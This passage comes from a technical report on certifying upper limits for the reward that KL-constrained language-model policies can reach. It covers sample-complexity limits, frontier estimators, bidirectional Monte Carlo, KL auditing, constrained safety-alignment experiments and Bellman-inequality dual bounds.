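With N ≤ e^ε samples and 95% confidence, the method returns an upper limit no better than the trivial maximum at least 80% of the time, even if the original model never scores above zero.

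The next table gives the counts for rewards between 0 and M when every sampled response scores 0, the most favourable result an auditor could get.

| KL budget, in nats | e^ε | Samples to certify any limit below M | Samples to certify a limit of M/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 148 | 440 | 260,000 |
| 20 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ |
| 50 | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6 × 10²² | 3.2 × 10⁴⁴ |

The third column is 3e^ε because 95% confidence takes about three times as many samples as the estimate in step 2. The last column grows like e^(2ε) because a policy can reach an average of M/2 by producing the unseen responses only half the time. That uses about half as many nats, so the auditor has to rule out far rarer responses. These counts apply to each prompt separately unless the auditor pools samples across prompts. A budget of 50 nats is only 0.1 nats per token for a 500-token response, so it is not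 extreme.

Capping the probability ratio reduces the number of samples the auditor needs. With a cap of 20, the auditor needs about 120 samples to certify a limit of M/2. With a KL budget of ln 20, which allows every policy that satisfies this cap and many others, the auditor needs about 4,800 samples to certify the same limit.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves the underlying result for KL divergence, and the steps above follow its proof. The result concerns a method that is given one distribution in full but only N samples from the other, and must produce a lower bound on the KL divergence between them that is valid with probability 1 − δ for any pair of distributions. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, that bound is at most ln N. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (Ozair, Lynch and colleagues, 2019)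 restates the result for a method given only samples from both distributions.

Their theorem also shows how slowly extra samples help. Let U be a high-confidence upper limit on ln Z. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality then makes E_π[r]/β − U a high-confidence lower bound on the KL of any known policy π. For a policy that always earns M, the theorem implies that M/β − U is at most ln N. Rearranging gives

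certified limit = βε + βU ≥ M − β(ln N − ε).

So the limit cannot fall below M until the sample size N exceeds e^ε. Beyond that, multiplying N by e lowers the limit's smallest possible value by only β.

McAllester and Stratos also found an error in an earlier paper's proof that a much smaller sample would be enough. The proof applied Hoeffding's inequality using the range of a variable instead of the range of its exponential, which was the quantity being averaged. An auditor could easily repeat this mistake. If a reward r lies between 0 and 1, its exponential exp(r/β) lies between 1 and 54.6 at β = 0.25. Used correctly, Hoeffding's inequality gives a limit of 0.83 for 50 responses with no success, compared with 0.60 from the exact calculation at the same β.

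Robust reinforcement learning has the same difficulty. Its dual formula, like the one in Kim and Sreenath's robot problem, gives a lower limit on performance in any environment within ε nats of a simulator. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* that when ε is above 1, the number of samples that suffices and the number that any algorithm needs both contain a factor of e^ε, so better statistical methods cannot remove the exponential.

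Their analysis makes an exception when ε is at least ln(1/p), where p is the smallest non-zero transition probability. The worst case is then the worst possible next state, and finding it takes roughly 1/p samples for each state and action, regardless of the accuracy required. This does not help with language models, whose individual responses can have probabilities as low as e⁻¹³⁴⁰, as in the adversarial search described earlier.

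A language-model auditor has one advantage over the methods in these theorems, because it can compute the exact probability of any response under the reference model. This alone doesn't remove the need to score exponentially many responses. If the high-scoring responses are scattered at random and have a total probability of 1/N, each response the auditor chooses to score has a 1/N chance of being one of them. To do better, the auditor needs some knowledge of how the reward model computes its scores.

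### Assuming a tail shape

If the auditor knows that the reward is sub-Gaussian with parameter σ, the limit is μ + √(2σ²ε), and only the mean μ needs estimating. A thousand responses are enough to estimate μ to within about 0.08σ with 95% confidence. At ε = 20 nats, this certifies that the gain is at most about 6.4σ. The method that assumes only that the reward has a maximum would need over a billion responses to certify anything.

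The saving depends entirely on the assumption, and a sample doesn't reach far enough into the tail to test it at large budgets. Suppose a class of responses with total probability 10⁻⁸ scores 20σ. A policy can produce only these responses with a KL divergence of 18.4 nats from the reference policy, so it stays within budget and gains about three times the limit implied by the assumption. A sample of 1,000 responses has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one of them.

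Wang calculates how much a false assumption raises the risk of a false certificate in the logged-episode problem. If the assumption lets a certifier stop after a quarter of the episodes it would otherwise need, the probability of a false certificate in the worst environment rises from δ to about the fourth root of δ, so a nominal error rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes about 1 in 10.

### The Apple estimators

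The estimators of Monteiro Paes and colleagues assume neither a maximum nor a particular tail, but they do not provide an upper confidence limit. They weight each of n sampled responses by exp(r/β). The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average, and the estimated KL is the weighted average reward divided by β, minus ln Ẑ. The printed definition swaps the optimisation and measurement scores in one term, but the proofs have them in the correct order. The swap has no effect when the auditor uses the same score for both.

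Both estimates converge to the true values if certain averages are finite. Under stronger conditions, the errors also shrink in proportion to 1/√n and approach a normal distribution. For the 0-or-1 reward at β = 0.25, the true gain is 0.345, and the paper's variance formula gives a standard error of 0.070 with 1,000 responses.

The normal approximation fails in small samples. With 50 responses, the estimated gain averages 0.214 and is zero in about 60% of audits. When it is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, because all the sampled scores are the same. The bootstrap, which the paper uses for its 95% bands, does not help, because it resamples the same 50 responses and never produces a score that the sample lacks.

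Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested convergence with Pythia 1B summarising Reddit posts and Zephyr-7B answering prompts designed to elicit harmful responses. They varied β from 0.05 to 5. The estimates usually settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but more slowly at small β. With 10 or 100 responses, the estimated frontier was consistently too low and stopped too early. The curves for 1,000 and 10,000 responses nearly coincided over most of the range, and the researchers concluded that about 1,000 are enough.

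The slowdown at small β happens because the relative variance of Ẑ is the chi-squared divergence between π_β and the reference model, divided by n, and this divergence grows as β shrinks. In the 0-or-1 example, the divergence is 0.36 at β = 0.5, 12 at β = 0.25 and 98 at β = 0.1, so a relative standard error of 10% for Ẑ takes about 36, 1,200 and 9,800 responses respectively. Chi-squared divergence is always at least e^KL − 1, so the number of responses these estimators need also grows at least exponentially with the KL divergence.

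The lowest estimated limit also cannot exceed the highest sampled score. Weighting the n sampled responses amounts to replacing the reference model with a uniform distribution over them. The KL from that distribution is at most ln n, which it reaches when one response has all the weight. At any budget of ln n or more, the lowest estimated limit therefore equals the highest sampled score. The table compares this ceiling with the true limit for a normal reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

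| Responses sampled | Largest KL the estimate can show, in nats | Highest sampled score, on average | True limit at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

This explains the early stopping in the small samples. It also affects the paper's main safety frontier, which uses 10,000 responses per prompt and ends at 9.14 nats, only 0.07 below the ceiling. Near that end, the curve reflects little more than the highest score in each sample, so the true limit could be noticeably higher. The agreement between the results for 1,000 and 10,000 responses is not evidence about budgets above 6.9 nats, because the smaller sample cannot reach them.

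A stable estimate can still be badly wrong at small budgets. Suppose the reference model scores 10 with probability 10⁻⁵ and otherwise scores 0. In 99% of audits, none of 1,000 sampled responses scores 10. The estimate of ln Z then stays at zero throughout, and the estimated limit at 1 nat and β = 0.5 is 0.5, but a permitted policy can earn about 1.18. The Apple estimators are useful for planning and for comparing training methods, but they can't establish that a reward is unattainable.

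### Bidirectional Monte Carlo

Bidirectional Monte Carlo estimates ln Z from below and above. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015) developed it in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* for Bayesian statistics, where comparing models requires a similar sum over very many possibilities. A forward run starts from an easy distribution and moves gradually towards the target. Its estimate of Z is unbiased, but the logarithm of that estimate is too low on average. A reverse run starts from an exact sample of the target and moves back, and the logarithm of its estimate is too high on average.

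*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapted the method to language models. For a KL budget, the target is the reweighted reference model π_β. In the simplest version, the auditor combines one exact sample from π_β with K − 1 ordinary responses from the reference model, averages exp(r/β) over all K and takes the logarithm. For the 0-or-1 reward with K = 50 and β = 0.25, this limit averages 0.384 and the ordinary estimate averages 0.332. The true value, 0.357, lies between the two averages.

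The full method builds K responses in parallel, one token at a time. A learned "twist" function predicts how well each partial response will score, and the algorithm copies promising ones and drops poor ones. In the upper-bound run, the algorithm always keeps the exact sample. A bad twist function loosens the bounds but does not invalidate them. Zhao and colleagues tested this on a small story-writing model, with a target limited to stories a classifier rated as more than 99% likely to be toxic. Ordinary sampling from the model generally found no such story, so its lower bound was useless. When the twist function also guided the choice of each token, both bounds became tight with orders of magnitude fewer samples.

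The upper bound holds only on average, so a single run can be too low. In the 0-or-1 example, about 39% of upper-bound runs return 0.25 because neither the exact sample nor any of the other 49 responses scores 1. The reciprocal of each reverse estimate of Z is an unbiased estimate of 1/Z, so by Markov's inequality a single run underestimates ln Z by more than ln 20, or about 3 nats, with probability at most 5%. To get a limit that holds with at least 95% probability, an auditor can add 3β to the limit from one run, or 0.3β to the highest limit from ten independent runs.

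Each of these runs needs its own exact sample from π_β. Grosse and colleagues get theirs free by working with simulated data, where the values that generated the data are themselves an exact sample of the target. They knew of no way to obtain accurate upper bounds on real data. For a reward with a known maximum M, rejection sampling works: draw a response from the reference model and accept it with probability exp((r − M)/β). The average number of draws per accepted response is

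exp(M/β)/Z(β) = exp(ε + (M − D(β))/β).

The number of draws is at least e^ε whenever the limit D(β) is no higher than M, so it again grows exponentially with ε. In the 0-or-1 example it is 36. Zhao and colleagues report that their toxic-story target could take hundreds of thousands of draws, and that they had no exact samples for a still sharper target.

Replacing the exact sample with an approximate one removes the guarantee. If the approximate sampler never finds the high-scoring responses, the upper and lower estimates can agree closely and both be too low. Grosse and colleagues relay a similar warning that very different algorithms can produce nearly the same value with high confidence and still be far from the truth.

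### Checking the policy's KL

The limit applies to a trained policy only if the policy is within the KL budget. To check this, the auditor samples responses from the policy, computes ln[π(y)/π0(y)] for each by summing the log-ratios of its tokens, and averages the results. This estimate of the KL is unbiased because no logarithm is taken after averaging, but the sample can miss rare responses.

The policy in the earlier example behaves like the reference model 99% of the time and otherwise produces one particular response, which has a log-probability of −1,340 under the reference model. Its KL is about 13.35 nats. A sample of 100 responses misses the unusual one with probability 0.37, and the estimated KL is then −0.01 nats. An auditor can reduce this error by computing the full KL between the two next-token distributions at every step, instead of using only the sampled token. Each term is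 then non-negative and includes tokens that the policy could have chosen but did not. The estimate still misses whatever would have followed those tokens.

A filter at deployment can guarantee an upper limit on the KL. The developer computes the log-ratio of each finished response and, if it exceeds a cap c, replaces the response with a fresh one from the reference model. The filtered policy's probability ratio is then at most e^c + 1, so its KL is at most ln(e^c + 1), barely above c. This limit may be far above the policy's actual KL, but it doesn't depend on a sample.

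Given an upper confidence limit on the policy's KL and another on ln Z, the certificate is

E_π[r] ≤ β × (upper limit on KL) + β × (upper limit on ln Z).

If each holds with 97.5% confidence, the certificate holds with at least 95%.

If the KL estimate is too low, the reported limit may be lower than the reward the policy can earn. Suppose the auditor in the 0-or-1 example measures 1 nat when the true KL is 1.4. The reported limit is 0.357, but the policy can earn up to 0.452. Adding the earlier correction of β for each extra nat gives a valid limit of 0.457. If the limit on ln Z is sound, a measured reward above 0.357 would reveal the error, but this check would not detect a policy that exceeds its KL budget and scores below 0.357.

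### Changes in the mix of prompts

The KL and ln Z are averages over prompts, so a certificate also depends on which prompts the auditor used. A policy could match the reference model on all but one prompt in 1,000 and have a KL of 500 nats on that one. Its average KL would be 0.5 nats, but a random sample of 1,000 prompts would include no such prompt with probability 0.37, and the estimated KL would then be zero.

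The certificate can also fail when users send a different mix of prompts. In the earlier example with equal numbers of hard and easy prompts, the limit was 0.717 for an average budget of 1 nat. The best policy used 1.37 nats on hard prompts and 0.63 on easy ones. If users send only easy prompts, this policy stays within budget, but its reward is 0.988, well above the certified limit. If they send only hard prompts, it exceeds the budget and its reward is 0.446, above the 0.357 limit for hard prompts at 1 nat.

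Z does not depend on the trained policy, so an auditor who has stored separate limits on ln Z and on KL for each type of prompt can reweight them for a new mix of prompts without sampling again. A type of prompt absent from the audit still needs its own samples. In long conversations, the policy itself changes the mix, because its earlier replies become part of later prompts.

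## Experiments: trained policies compared with the limit

A developer can plot an estimated limit beside real training runs to see how far their reward falls below it, although the estimate is not guaranteed to be a true upper limit. Monteiro Paes and colleagues made this comparison for two tasks. Other experiments test whether training with multipliers finds the inner maximum and meets the constraints.

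### The estimated frontier and 92 training runs

The Apple comparison uses the same two tasks as the estimator tests described earlier: summarisation with Pythia-1B and safety with Zephyr-7B. For the safety task, the researchers trained their own reward model on human safety preferences. They estimated each frontier from 10,000 responses per prompt, with β between 0.01 and 10.

The experiments compared each frontier with best-of-n for n up to 10,000 and with three training methods. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) raises the reward in small, clipped steps. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. DPO (direct preference optimisation) trains directly on the preference pairs, without a reward model. The sweep covered 92 runs with different penalty weights, learning rates and other settings.

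The table shows the highest gain in average reward within each frontier's KL range, with that gain as a percentage of the estimated limit in brackets.

| Method | Safety, up to 9.14 nats | Summarisation, up to 7.96 nats |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated limit | 2.764 | 0.387 |
| Best-of-n | 2.722 (98%) | 0.385 (99%) |
| GRPO | 2.117 (77%) | 0.282 (73%) |
| PPO | 2.084 (75%) | 0.214 (55%) |
| DPO | 1.690 (61%) | 0.218 (56%) |

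The three training methods were well below the frontier at every KL tested. The PPO figure for summarisation is generous because it counts the two highest runs, which the researchers left out of their main plot as too noisy. The next best run gained 0.187.

Poor settings probably explain some of the shortfall for PPO, whose gains ranged from 0.918 to 2.084 across 13 safety runs. They are less likely to explain GRPO's shortfall, because its 13 safety runs all gained between 1.886 and 2.117 even though the penalty weight varied almost sevenfold. DPO's shortfall is harder to interpret because DPO never optimises the reward model that defines the frontier.

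The researchers also repeated the PPO and GRPO runs with five random seeds and measured the area under each curve of gain against KL. The area varied little for safety, from 4.8 to 5.1 for PPO and from 3.8 to 4.2 for GRPO. It varied more for summarisation, from 1.7 to 2.4 for PPO and from 1.3 to 2.0 for GRPO. These areas do not seem to cover the same KL range as the table. Over 7.96 nats, an area of 2.4 would mean an average gain of 0.30, but no PPO run in the sweep gained more than 0.214.

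Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest two possible causes of the shortfall but leave the question open. One is that training uses far fewer responses per prompt than best-of-n; the best GRPO safety run used 16 at a time. The other is that the reward is poorly calibrated, and they cite work in which recalibrating the reward closed the gap between reinforcement learning and best-of-n.

### What the high-KL end shows

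Best-of-n gives a lower limit on the optimum that doesn't depend on the estimated frontier. With n = 10,000, its KL is at most 8.21 nats, so every best-of-n policy in the experiment is within 9.14 nats. One of them gained 2.722 on the safety task, while no GRPO checkpoint in that range gained more than 2.117. Up to sampling error, GRPO therefore fell at least 0.6 short of the attainable reward.

The figure of 2.764 is much weaker evidence about what is unattainable, because the safety frontier ends just below the sampling ceiling of 9.21 nats. At that point it reflects little more than the highest sampled scores. The summarisation frontier ends 1.25 nats below the ceiling, where the weight is about as concentrated as if it were spread evenly over three or four responses per prompt.

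This makes the close agreement between best-of-n and the frontier less informative at high KL, because best-of-10,000 also returns the highest of 10,000 scores. The two would nearly agree at that point even if the true limit were much higher.

Assuming normally distributed rewards gives a sense of how large the error could be. The best of 10,000 normal scores averages 3.85 standard deviations above the mean. If the safety rewards were normal with the same spread on every prompt, a gain of 2.722 would imply a standard deviation of about 0.71. The true limit at 9.14 nats would then be about 3.02, and best-of-n would reach 90% of it instead of 98%. The same calculation for summarisation gives a limit of 0.40, close to the estimated 0.387.

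At lower KL the estimates are more reliable, and theory also predicts that best-of-n will do well there. For a normal reward, it achieves 91% of the limit at the same KL when n is 4 and 93% when n is 100. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite a proof that best-of-n cannot reach the frontier at any finite n, so its closeness to the frontier in the plots is an empirical finding about these reward models.

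The likely errors would make the plotted shortfall too small, so the conclusion that the trained policies fall short still holds. The estimated frontier may be too low, and sampling may have missed some of a trained policy's drift, in which case its point belongs further to the right, where the limit is higher. But if the estimated frontier is too low, a better-trained policy might land above the plotted curve. The paper shades the region above that curve as unachievable, which is correct only for the exact frontier.

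Best-of-n also needs a lot of computation to recover the missing reward. Under the same normal assumption, matching GRPO's gain of 2.117 would take a little over 400 responses per prompt, each scored by the reward model. GRPO needs extra computation only during training, after which it generates one response per prompt. The comparison accounts for KL but not computation, so it does not show that a developer should prefer best-of-n.

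### A gridworld with an exact inner maximum

Paternain and colleagues could find the exact inner maximum in the small gridworld mentioned earlier. An agent travels to a goal over one of two bridges, an unsafe one on the shorter route or a safe one that requires a detour. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step spent elsewhere. The constraint requires it to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99% probability.

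At a fixed multiplier, the inner maximisation is a shortest-path problem, which Dijkstra's algorithm solves exactly. The researchers ran the multiplier updates once with this exact solution and once with a single policy-gradient step per update. The plotted duality gap effectively vanished with the exact solution, but with single gradient steps it fell more slowly and settled near zero without reaching it.

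Both runs used the same grid, constraint and table of action probabilities, so they had the same true duality gap. The remaining error in the second run must come from the unfinished inner search. For a language model, we cannot separate the duality gap from the search error using the training log, because nobody has an exact run to compare it with.

Exact maximisation still does not directly produce the best permitted policy. Dijkstra's algorithm returns one path, which either always crosses the unsafe bridge or never does. A policy that used its full allowance would take the shortcut 1% of the time. The same difficulty arose in the three-policy example, where the best multiplier left three policies tied.

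Paternain and colleagues then merged neighbouring squares, so that the agent had to use the same action probabilities throughout each block. Coarser tables gave larger gaps, and with the coarsest table the agent could not learn a successful policy. These results agree with the theorem linking the loss to the parametrisation gap ν, but they are weaker evidence than the first comparison because a coarse table may also make the search harder.

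### Safety thresholds in language-model training

Zhang and colleagues, whose bound on a network's duality gap appeared earlier, trained the 7-billion-parameter model Alpaca-7B to be more helpful while raising its average safety score by at least a threshold b. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety. The experiment compared two ways of choosing the multiplier λ on the safety constraint:

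1. The one-shot method, from Huang and colleagues, estimates the best λ from reference-model responses with the closed formula. It then trains the network at that λ for four epochs.
2. The multi-shot method starts from the same λ but trains for one epoch at a time. After each of the first three epochs, it samples new responses from the current network and adjusts λ according to their safety scores.

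Both methods used DPO for the training itself. The table shows the average improvements over the reference model on test prompts.

| Threshold b | Safety, one-shot | Safety, multi-shot | Helpfulness, one-shot | Helpfulness, multi-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 | 3.47 | 7.33 | 9.27 |
| 4 | 1.88 | 3.47 | 7.48 | 9.27 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 5.76 | 7.25 | 9.77 |
| 6 | 5.23 | 6.15 | 8.43 | 8.85 |
| 7 | 6.50 | 7.14 | 6.93 | 8.63 |
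| 8 | 9.29 | 8.73 | 4.39 | 7.04 |
| 9 | 9.57 | 11.42 | 4.27 | 6.88 |

The multi-shot entries for thresholds 3 and 4 match to three decimal places, including their confidence intervals, so one row may be a copying error.

On average, the achieved safety differed from the threshold by 1.5 points with the one-shot method and by 0.7 with the multi-shot method. The one-shot policies met two of the seven thresholds and the multi-shot policies met six. Sampling error makes the count of six less certain, because the 95% confidence interval lies wholly above the threshold in only three multi-shot cases (5, 8 and 9) and includes it in the other four. For the one-shot method, the interval lies wholly below the threshold in five cases.

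A miss of this size matters because the dual value is an upper limit only for policies that meet the safety threshold. At b = 5, the one-shot policy falls 2.7 points short on safety. If the multiplier λ were 0.5, its upper limit would be about 1.36 higher than the limit for policies that meet the threshold. At b = 9, the policy exceeds the threshold by 2.4 points, so the limit still holds, but the policy has probably given up some helpfulness.

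Part of the one-shot method's error may come from how it estimates λ. The researchers drew 64 responses to each of 600 prompts and set β to 0.1. At that β, a response whose combined score is one point lower than another's gets about 1/22,000 of the other's weight. The scores in this experiment range over tens of points, so the estimate must often rest on a single response per prompt. It also cannot represent a policy more than ln 64, or about 4.2 nats, from the reference model. These problems can make the estimated λ wrong even though the paper reports that it settles by 64 responses.

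The multi-shot method corrects λ using the trained network's behaviour, so it can compensate for errors in both the first estimate and the training. This adds about 150 minutes of generating and scoring responses, bringing the total to about six hours per model.

Six of the seven multi-shot policies beat their one-shot counterparts on both scores. They may still be no closer to the constrained optimum, because the objective also subtracts a KL penalty, which the results tables do not report. Some of the extra helpfulness could come from drifting further from the reference model. The comparison also includes no dual value, so it does not show how much more helpfulness was attainable at each safety level.

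Zhang and colleagues also trained a LLaMA2-7B model with two constraints, one on harmlessness and one on humour, at 14 pairs of thresholds. Seven of the 14 policies satisfy both constraints by their average scores, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policies generally do. Most of the misses are small, but with thresholds of 0.3 for harmlessness and 1.2 for humour, the policy scored 0.18 and 0.94.

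### Oscillation and the remedies for it

The multi-shot method trains for a whole epoch between changes to λ. Cheaper methods update the policy and the multiplier together, which can make both of them circle the solution. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* explains the effect with a bilinear game, in which one player raises the product xy by changing x and the other lowers it by changing y. The solution is x = y = 0. With a step size of α, the simultaneous updates are

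x ← x + αy and y ← y − αx.

Each update multiplies x² + y² by 1 + α², so the pair spirals outward at any step size. At α = 0.1, its distance from the solution doubles in about 140 steps. The average over all the steps can still converge, but a developer deploys the last policy rather than the average.

A KL penalty pulls the policy inward, which can stop the spiral. In the paper's two-response problem, β is 0.05 and both step sizes are 0.6. Linearising the simultaneous updates around the optimum shows that the spiral grows when the multiplier's step size is above about 0.24 and shrinks when it is below. Standard training therefore fails in that example because the multiplier moves too fast for a penalty this weak. A smaller multiplier step would also fix it, but convergence would be slow.

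The paper's own remedy is an optimistic update, which uses a prediction of the next gradient. For the multiplier, it replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1). If the gradient is shrinking, the update slows down before it overshoots. The paper proves that the last policy and multiplier converge at a geometric rate when the optimisation is over all possible policies. For neural networks, it proves convergence only to a neighbourhood of the solution, whose size depends on the training error and on the smallest probability that a policy gives to any response. That probability is tiny for long responses, so the theorem is unlikely to give a useful numerical guarantee.

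The researchers also tested the method on Alpaca-7B, with PPO for the policy and the optimistic correction for the multiplier. They deliberately chose large step sizes that make standard training unstable. The optimistic run met the safety constraint and kept a competitive reward, while the standard run ended with worse safety. The result shows that the correction makes training more robust to bad settings, but carefully tuned standard training might also have succeeded.

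Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, address a different weakness, the error in the learned scores. They object that the analysis of the one-shot method assumes the optimal policy is feasible under the learned cost model, which is hard to verify, and that the multi-shot analysis does not track errors in preference learning. Their method first trains a policy for reward alone with DPO, then uses that policy as a source of reward information while training a second policy on cost comparisons, so it needs no separate cost model.

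The new training objective provably has the same optimal solutions as the usual constrained problem, and there are proven bounds on how far preference errors can lower the objective or break the constraint. A version that collects new comparisons during training removes the assumption that the original data cover all the relevant responses. But the optimal solutions may still be hard to find, so the Lagrangian value measured in training can still be too low.

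### Penalty weights and KL budgets

Most of these experiments set a penalty weight, β, rather than a KL budget, and the weight is a poor predictor of how far a policy will drift. A policy scores better than the reference model on the penalised objective whenever its KL is less than its reward gain divided by β.

| Run | β | Reward gain | KL at which the penalty cancels the gain, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
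| Safety, best GRPO run | 0.02 | 2.117 | 106 |
| Alpaca-7B, multi-shot at b = 5 | 0.1 | 9.77 | 98 |
| Summarisation, best GRPO run | 0.07 | 0.282 | 4.0 |
| Summarisation, GRPO run with the smallest β | 0.00001 | 0.175 | 17,500 |

The last column is a break-even point, not a measurement, and it assumes that the penalty applies to the KL of the whole response. Some training code averages the penalty over tokens instead, which makes the penalty even weaker for long responses.

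In the Apple experiments, the frontier estimator set the KL range at 9.14 or 7.96 nats, and the researchers only compared checkpoints within it. Some runs levelled off or oscillated before reaching the end of the range. Training that stops at a preset KL, as in the GOPO experiments, is closer to a real budget. The summarisation run with almost no penalty had the lowest gain of the 15 GRPO runs, so a weaker penalty did not help the policy achieve a larger gain within its first 8 nats.

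Other recent training drops the KL term. DAPO, a 2025 recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University for training reasoning models, removes it because such models are expected to move far from their starting point. DAPO still clips each update, which restrains the change from one update to the next but puts no fixed limit on the total drift.

Without a KL constraint, the upper limit is the highest score of any possible response. An unlimited budget ε makes βε infinite for every positive β, so only β = 0 gives a useful limit. The Lagrangian is then the expected reward, and its maximum over all policies is that highest score. The limit is 1 when answers are marked right or wrong and a right answer exists, but it may be unknown for a learned reward model with no cap on its scores.

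An auditor can apply the KL limit to a model trained without a KL term by measuring the finished policy's KL from the reference model. If the policy has drifted far, though, this limit may be no tighter than the trivial one. For example, on problems that the reference model solves 1% of the time, a KL of 4.6 nats is enough for a perfect score.

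## Computation: dual bounds supplied or checked by neural networks

An upper limit can be false if the search for the inner maximum stops too early. Developers can instead train a network to supply the multipliers. Bad training then makes the limit loose but not false, provided they compute the inner maximum exactly or bound it from above, and check that the multipliers meet any required conditions. How difficult this is varies widely between sequential decisions, option pricing and the verification of neural networks.

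### Value functions and the Bellman inequality

Suppose an agent in state s takes an action a, earns r(s, a) and moves to a random next state s′. Each later step counts for γ times as much as the one before, with γ below 1. A value function V assigns a number to every state. It satisfies the Bellman inequality if, for every state and every action,

V(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Any bounded V with this property is an upper limit on the discounted reward of every policy, as *Bounding Procedures for Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (2011) notes for the optimal one. The proof takes three steps:

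1. Follow any policy from a starting state s₀. The inequality holds for every action, so it holds on average over the policy's actions, and V(s₀) is at least the expected value of r₀ + γV(s₁).
2. Apply the inequality again to V(s₁), then to V(s₂), and so on. After k steps, V(s₀) is at least the expected discounted reward of those k steps plus γᵏE[V(s_k)].
3. Since V is bounded, the last term shrinks to zero as k grows. What remains is the policy's whole expected discounted reward.

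This is weak duality for the occupancy measures in Paternain and colleagues' earlier proof. In that formulation, each state has a constraint that its discounted visits must match its discounted arrivals, and V(s) is the multiplier on that constraint.

Suppose an agent in state A can either stay and earn 1, or earn nothing and move to state B, where it earns 2 at every step. With γ = 0.9, the best possible return is 20 from B and 18 from A. Say a network outputs V(A) = 19 and V(B) = 20. Staying in A gives 1 + 0.9 × 19 = 18.1, moving gives 0.9 × 20 = 18, and B gives 2 + 0.9 × 20 = 20. None of these values exceeds V for the state it was computed from, so 19 is a valid upper limit on the return from A.

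If the inequality fails by at most δ, then V(s) + δ/(1 − γ) satisfies it and is the corrected limit. Adding a constant c to V raises the left side by c and the right side by only γc, a net gain of (1 − γ)c, which equals δ when c = δ/(1 − γ). Fathi and Lee (2026), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning*, prove a two-sided version, in which V differs from the optimal value by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the largest error in Bellman's equation.

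The correction can be large. If the network outputs V(A) = 15 and V(B) = 19, the worst violation is 2.1, for the move from A to B. With γ = 0.9, the correction is 21, and the limit from A becomes 36. That is looser than the obvious limit of 20, which holds because no step earns more than 2.

Replacing V(s) with the largest value of r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] over actions can easily tighten a valid V. The result still satisfies the inequality and is never higher than V. In the valid example, one update lowers the limit from A to 18.1, and a second lowers it to the exact value of 18. Fathi and Lee build their method on this property. They work with costs, so their inequalities are reversed, and they represent V as a weighted sum of simple functions. Each round adds the updated V to the list of functions and solves for new weights. When the program includes the constraint for every state and action,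 the method converges to the optimal value.

### The version with a KL penalty

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. Suppose every nat of drift costs β. Write Q(s, a) for r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. The condition on V becomes

V(s) ≥ β ln Σ π0(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/β), summed over actions a.

The Donsker–Varadhan inequality implies that, at each state, the right-hand side is at least the policy's average Q minus β times the KL of its next-action distribution. Repeating the three steps above then shows that V(s₀) is at least the policy's expected discounted reward minus β times its expected discounted KL.

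Text has a maximum length and needs no discounting, so we can set γ = 1. The reward arrives with the last token, V is zero once the response is finished, and the KLs of the individual tokens add up to the KL of the whole response. Every policy within the budget therefore satisfies

E_π[r] ≤ βε + V(prompt),

with V(prompt) averaged over prompts if there are several. The smallest V that meets the condition gives V(prompt) = β ln Z, so the best possible network recovers the closed formula. Any other valid V gives a limit on β ln Z from above, without the sampling error of an estimated Z.

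Suppose the reference model writes two letters, each of which is "a" with probability 0.1 and "b" otherwise, and only the response "aa" scores 1. This is the earlier 0-or-1 example with a success rate of 0.01, so the limit at β = 0.25 and 1 nat is 0.357. The smallest valid V is 0.107 at the start, 0.4625 after "a" and 0 after "b". A network that outputs 0.18, 0.5 and 0.05 for these states also meets the condition everywhere but gives a looser limit of 0.43.

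A network that outputs 0.084, 0.4 and 0 meets the condition at the start but violates it by 0.0625 after "a". The resulting limit is 0.334, which a permitted policy can exceed. Without discounting, the correction is the sum of the worst violations at each position, here 0 + 0.0625, which raises the limit to about 0.40. In a 500-token response, a worst violation of 0.01 at each position would add 5 to the limit.

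### Why sampled states are not enough

The worst violation must be taken over every state, including those nobody would sample. Suppose a response has ten letters from a 26-letter alphabet, and one string scores 1 while all others score 0. A network outputs V = 0 for every unfinished response. Without a KL penalty, the Bellman inequality holds everywhere except where the correct tenth letter follows the nine correct ones. That is one of about 1.5 × 10¹⁴ combinations of text and next letter, so a million random checks would find it with probability about 7 in a billion. If they miss it, the auditor would report an upper limit of 0, although a policy that always writes the string earns 1.

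Fathi and Lee use a theorem that limits how common violations are when a linear program chooses V to satisfy a random sample of the inequalities. With ten adjustable weights, about 11,200 samples ensure with 95% confidence that at most 1% of state–action pairs violate the inequality, however many states exist. But a good policy may spend much of its time in that 1%. To bound the error in V, they also need a constant that compares how often the optimal policy visits violating states with how often the sampling finds them. In the ten-letter example, this constant would be enormous. The theorem also requires the program to be convex in the weights, so it does not cover the weights of a neural network.

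Earlier work had the same difficulty. According to *A Linearly Relaxed Approximate Linear Program for Markov Decision Processes* (2017), the original guarantee for sampled constraints applied only to samples from an idealised distribution that depends on the optimal policy. Dropping constraints can also leave the linear program with no finite solution. *Approximate Dynamic Programming via Sum of Squares Programming* (2012) avoids sampling in some problems by turning infinitely many inequalities into one algebraic condition, but warns that sampling the inequalities instead loses the theoretical guarantee.

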